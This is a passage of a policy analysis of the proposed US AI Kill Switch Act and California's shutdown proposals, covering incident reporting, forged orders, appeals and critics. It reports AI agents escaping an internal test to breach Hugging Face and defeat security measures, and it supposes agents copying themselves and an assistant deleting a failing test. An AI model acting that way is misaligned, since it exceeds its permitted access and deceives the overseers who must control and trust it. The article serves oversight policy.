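These triggers would let the secretary act earlier, but the last one is very broad. An AI assistant asked to fix a faulty program might delete the test that reveals the fault. It would arguably have pursued a goal that nobody intended, but that would not justify shutting down the model. The bill requires the response to be proportionate to the incident, but it would be clearer to list the dangerous actions, such as copying model weights to an outside machine or creating an unauthorised administrator account.

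Homeland Security must also learn about an incident in time to act. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, so a report under this rule would have been due by 4 August. By then OpenAI had stopped the last known copy of the models involved, and a secretary who first heard of the attack from the company's report might have had no copies left to shut down.

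### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

The sponsors cited the attack as a reason for the bill, but it may not count as a covered incident. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

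OpenAI could argue that its agents were still taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI might rely on that phrase instead.

The model's unreleased status is probably less of an obstacle. The law applies only to companies that offer a large AI system to customers, but it defines a covered system solely by how much computing power went into it. If OpenAI qualified because of its commercial models, an order might also cover an internal one. Congress could remove both doubts by explicitly covering unreleased models and excluding tests only while they stay inside their controlled environment. Without the second change, the law might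 not apply when a dangerous test escapes, which is when an outside order could be most useful.

### What the company would have to do

A company would need to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

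The gentler measures could prevent a lot of unnecessary damage. If criminals were attacking a bank through a model's ability to run programs, the company could disable that ability while hospitals kept using the model to summarise patients' notes. The bill doesn't require the secretary to try a gentler measure first, and an immediate shutdown might be justified if an agent were copying itself to new machines every minute.

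The company must carry out an order "as soon as practicable", keep the model's weights and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has obeyed. Homeland Security must then check this through an audit, operating data, an inspection or some other examination. That is better than accepting the company's word, but a full audit may take weeks. In an emergency, officials would want evidence within minutes, such as power readings from the servers together with a list of everywhere the company runs the model.

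Keeping the weights makes it possible to investigate the incident and to restart the service if the order was a mistake. The saved copy needs protection, because an intruder who stole it could run the model elsewhere. The bill doesn't specify where the company should keep the copy or who may access it.

A company that broke the law could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency rules. For a company earning $500 million a year from the system, the higher fine would be almost 15 times its average daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year makes about $137 million a day, so it could refuse an order, keep selling and pay the maximum fine with about 15% of its revenue. Homeland Security could ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court, but that would take time too.

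Another clause exempts companies from fines for technical defects that they correct within 30 days of discovering them. This could encourage companies to look for faults and report them. However, a company that never tested its switch and discovered during an emergency that it didn't work might avoid a fine by repairing it afterwards. Lawmakers could limit the exemption to defects that a company finds in its own tests.

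### How would a company recognise a false order?

Suppose a manager at an AI company receives an email at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. It appears to come from the Secretary of Homeland Security and orders the company to shut down its main model immediately. The manager has never seen a real order and knows that disobeying one could cost $20 million a day. If the email is forged and the manager obeys, the attacker has caused a false stop without breaking into anything. If it's genuine and the manager waits until Monday, the result is a missed stop.

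The bill has no rules on how a company should check that an order is genuine or protect the switch from thieves and dishonest employees. CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems within 180 days of enactment. The first compulsory rules would be due after 90 days, so companies might have to build their switches before the standards were published.

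The department could give each company its public key in advance and sign its orders the way an operator signs a stop command, with the same protections against reuse. The manager would check the signature and then call the department on a number exchanged beforehand, because a forged email could list the forger's own number.

These checks might take ten minutes. "As soon as practicable" allows time for that, and stating this explicitly in the rule would remove a nervous manager's reason to skip them. In a severe emergency, the company could block suspicious accounts or isolate the affected servers while it verified the order, since those steps are easy to undo if the order turns out to be false.

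A signature wouldn't protect against a dishonest official or an intruder who controlled the department's signing system, so two officials should have to sign a complete shutdown. The bill requires the secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't require their agreement, so one person could make the final decision. The consultations could still cause delay. If each of the three officials has an independent 90% chance of being reachable within an hour, there is only a 73% chance that all three will be. Each of them needs a deputy who can act at night.

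The company's own staff are the last defence against a false order. No single employee should be able to change the list of government keys that the company accepts, because an intruder with that employee's login could add a false key and use it to send an order that passed every check.

Companies also need to rehearse with the department, which could order them every few months to stop a small test service. A practice order would have to be impossible to confuse with a real one, because a company that assumed every order was a drill would ignore a real one.

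### Appealing an order

Under the bill, a company that receives an order at noon on a Monday has until noon on Wednesday to ask the secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to decide, and the request fails if there is no answer. The company might therefore wait until the following Monday to learn that the order still stands.

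The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill doesn't say the company has to wait for the secretary's answer first. It provides no compensation for a mistaken shutdown, so a company earning $50 billion a year could lose nearly $1 billion in a week.

Keeping an order in force during an appeal makes sense, because otherwise a company could keep a dangerous system running by appealing. But the bill should also specify when an order ends. It sets no expiry date for orders and doesn't require the secretary to lift one once the danger has passed.

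A shutdown order could lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. The company should then be allowed to restart the system, but the system shouldn't restart automatically. If the order lapsed because a court's computers failed or a judge was late, the company could keep the system off if it still considered it dangerous.

### California's proposal

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill that included a kill-switch requirement. He returned to the idea after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), issued on 18 September, mentions AI agents working alone and together to defeat security measures.

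Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* explains that the order asked experts to judge whether a compulsory switch would be feasible and effective, and to make recommendations by 16 November. It didn't require anyone to install one. Two days after the deadline, Newsom presented proposals that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

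According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, state officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control before issuing an order. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The developer could challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

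| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | State officials |
| Who stops the system | The company | The company |
| What justifies an order | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 48 hours for critical safety incidents |
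| Testing before an emergency | None required by the bill | Developers must demonstrate that they can shut down their models |
| Appeal | To the secretary, and to a federal appeals court | To a court, which could suspend the order |
| End of the order | No rule | Once the imminent danger has passed |
| Position in late November 2026 | In a House committee | Not binding without new legislation |

California's version would work better because officials could act before people died and would learn about incidents sooner. Under a 48-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report its connection to the Hugging Face attack by 22 July, while it was still shutting down the models involved.

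In the September order, Newsom also asked how an independent organisation could keep checking that a company's switch worked, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). These checks would be a valuable safeguard if inspectors tested real shutdowns and tried to trick staff with false orders. Inspectors who only read a company's written plan could approve a switch that didn't work. No inspector should have the power to use the switch, since that would give thieves another set of logins to steal.

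Inspectors also need to be independent of the companies they check. According to CalMatters, a staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The California panel suggests that the state could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

The accounts differ on whether California could order a stop without first asking the company to act. CalMatters says the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system, while UA.News describes officials ordering a stop as soon as they have the necessary evidence. Asking the company first would usually be faster, because its staff know the system. The law should still let officials act if nobody answers, or if an intruder or the AI system itself might have taken over the company's communications.

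Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that words like "emergency" don't tell anyone what evidence is needed. The blog was working from summaries, so its criticism may not apply to the full recommendations, but the difficulty it identifies is real. A threshold such as ten deaths is easy to check, but it is met only after people have died. A word such as "imminent" allows an earlier stop but leaves more to an official's judgement. A law could use both kinds of trigger, perhaps by letting officials order a short, limited stop in response to a warning sign and requiring stronger evidence to extend it.

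### Which government decides?

A state's shutdown order could affect people far beyond the state. Newsom's executive order says that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. If state officials ordered one of them to stop a model completely, a hospital in Texas that used the model would lose it too.

Congress may limit the state's power. The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill from July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. That list doesn't clearly include shutdown orders, so California might keep the power to order a stop but lose the audits and early reports that would help it use that power well. According to a summary that one of the sponsors released on 19 November, the bill's new text would keep state laws that offer more protection,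 but that text had not been released a week later.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A third federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would let officials stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger, but its sponsors had published only an outline by 19 November.

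If all these proposals became law, a company could receive orders from Homeland Security, the commerce secretary and California on the same night. It could comply by obeying the strictest order, but restarting the system would be harder. The safest rule, which also suits owners and operators who share a server, is to keep the system off until everyone who ordered it to stop has lifted their order. The company would then need to know who could sign for each government, and each government would need a deadline for its review so that one office couldn't keep the system off through neglect.

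Each additional authority that can order a stop also gives attackers another way to cause a false one. If a company accepts orders from three offices, an attacker needs to compromise only the least secure. A single federal office could check every order and pass it on with its own signature. But if that office failed, nobody could deliver a genuine order, so each government would still need a backup route to the company.

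### Restricting a model by export order

Even without a kill-switch law, the US government has already restricted access to AI models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, Lieu and Moran said when they introduced their bill that the Department of Commerce had used export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of the models' advanced cyber capabilities.

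Export controls let a government forbid a company to supply certain products to certain foreigners. When the product is a model that people use over the internet, a letter from the government can work as a remote off-switch, though the company itself blocks the users.

An order like this can cut off users it doesn't cover. Suppose it bars foreign customers from a model with ten million users, and the company can't tell where two million of them come from. The company can block those two million along with the known foreigners, but some Americans will lose access by mistake. If it has no reliable way to sort its users before the deadline, it may have to turn the model off for everyone. A company that could identify its customers could obey without shutting off the whole model, but it would have to collect more information about them.

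The sponsors describe a restriction based on what the models could do. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require an incident, a proportionate response and a quick chance to appeal. These conditions would give companies some protection if officials used the Act instead of broader powers. But nothing in the bill makes it the only route to a shutdown, so an official who found its conditions inconvenient could still look for another law that allowed a similar order.

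Letters restricting exports also need authentication, because a company that has just received a genuine one may easily believe a forged second one. They should be protected by the same signatures and prearranged phone numbers as shutdown orders.

### The case against giving governments this power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal website Lawfare, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who gives a shutdown order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to issue the order. It only partly settles what the order shuts off, because a "system" might mean one model, every version of it or every product that uses it. The objection is most convincing on when an order is justified, given how much behaviour might count as pursuing an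 unintended goal.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* makes a broader case, relying mostly on Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use the law quickly enough to end a cyberattack. The Hugging Face incident supports his view, since OpenAI took ten days to stop the last known copy of its own models, and an outside official would have known less than OpenAI's staff.

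However, the bill would also make companies prepare a switch in advance, which they could use without waiting for an order. This requirement may be more useful than the secretary's power. An order would matter mainly when a company could stop its system but chose not to, perhaps because it disagreed about the danger or feared losing customers. Congress could require companies to build and test a switch without letting the government trigger it.

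Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the law requires and then stop improving. This could happen if inspectors checked only that a switch existed. Regular tests that measured, for example, how many minutes it took to stop every copy would give companies something to improve.

Reason's comparison with drones is less persuasive. The magazine blames years of approvals and paperwork for holding back American drone companies while China took the lead. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't require companies to get approval before releasing a model. It would burden them, especially any that had to redesign their service, but less than waiting years for approval would. The $500 million revenue threshold would also spare new companies.

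Thierer is right that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. If officials stopped an American model, some users would move to a foreign one, and so might an agent whose harness could switch providers. That limits what an order can achieve against an escaped agent. The objection is weaker when the danger comes from a company's model running on the company's own machines, because stopping those machines ends that danger whatever other countries do.

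The objection that governments could abuse the switch is harder to answer. *Reason* cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because it could threaten free speech. Many people now use AI models to find information and write, so an official who could turn them off might be tempted to do so during a protest or an election.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident, and the suspension would have to be proportionate. But the bill doesn't require the account to have any connection to the incident. After a real emergency, an official might try to use the order to silence a critic who had broken a minor terms-of-service rule.

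Congress could prevent this by limiting suspensions to accounts involved in the incident and letting each affected user appeal, a right the bill gives only to the company. It could also require the government to publish every order within a few days, with the reason and the names of the officials who signed it. The bill already requires a report to Congress on each order, but if only lawmakers see it, users won't learn why their accounts stopped working.
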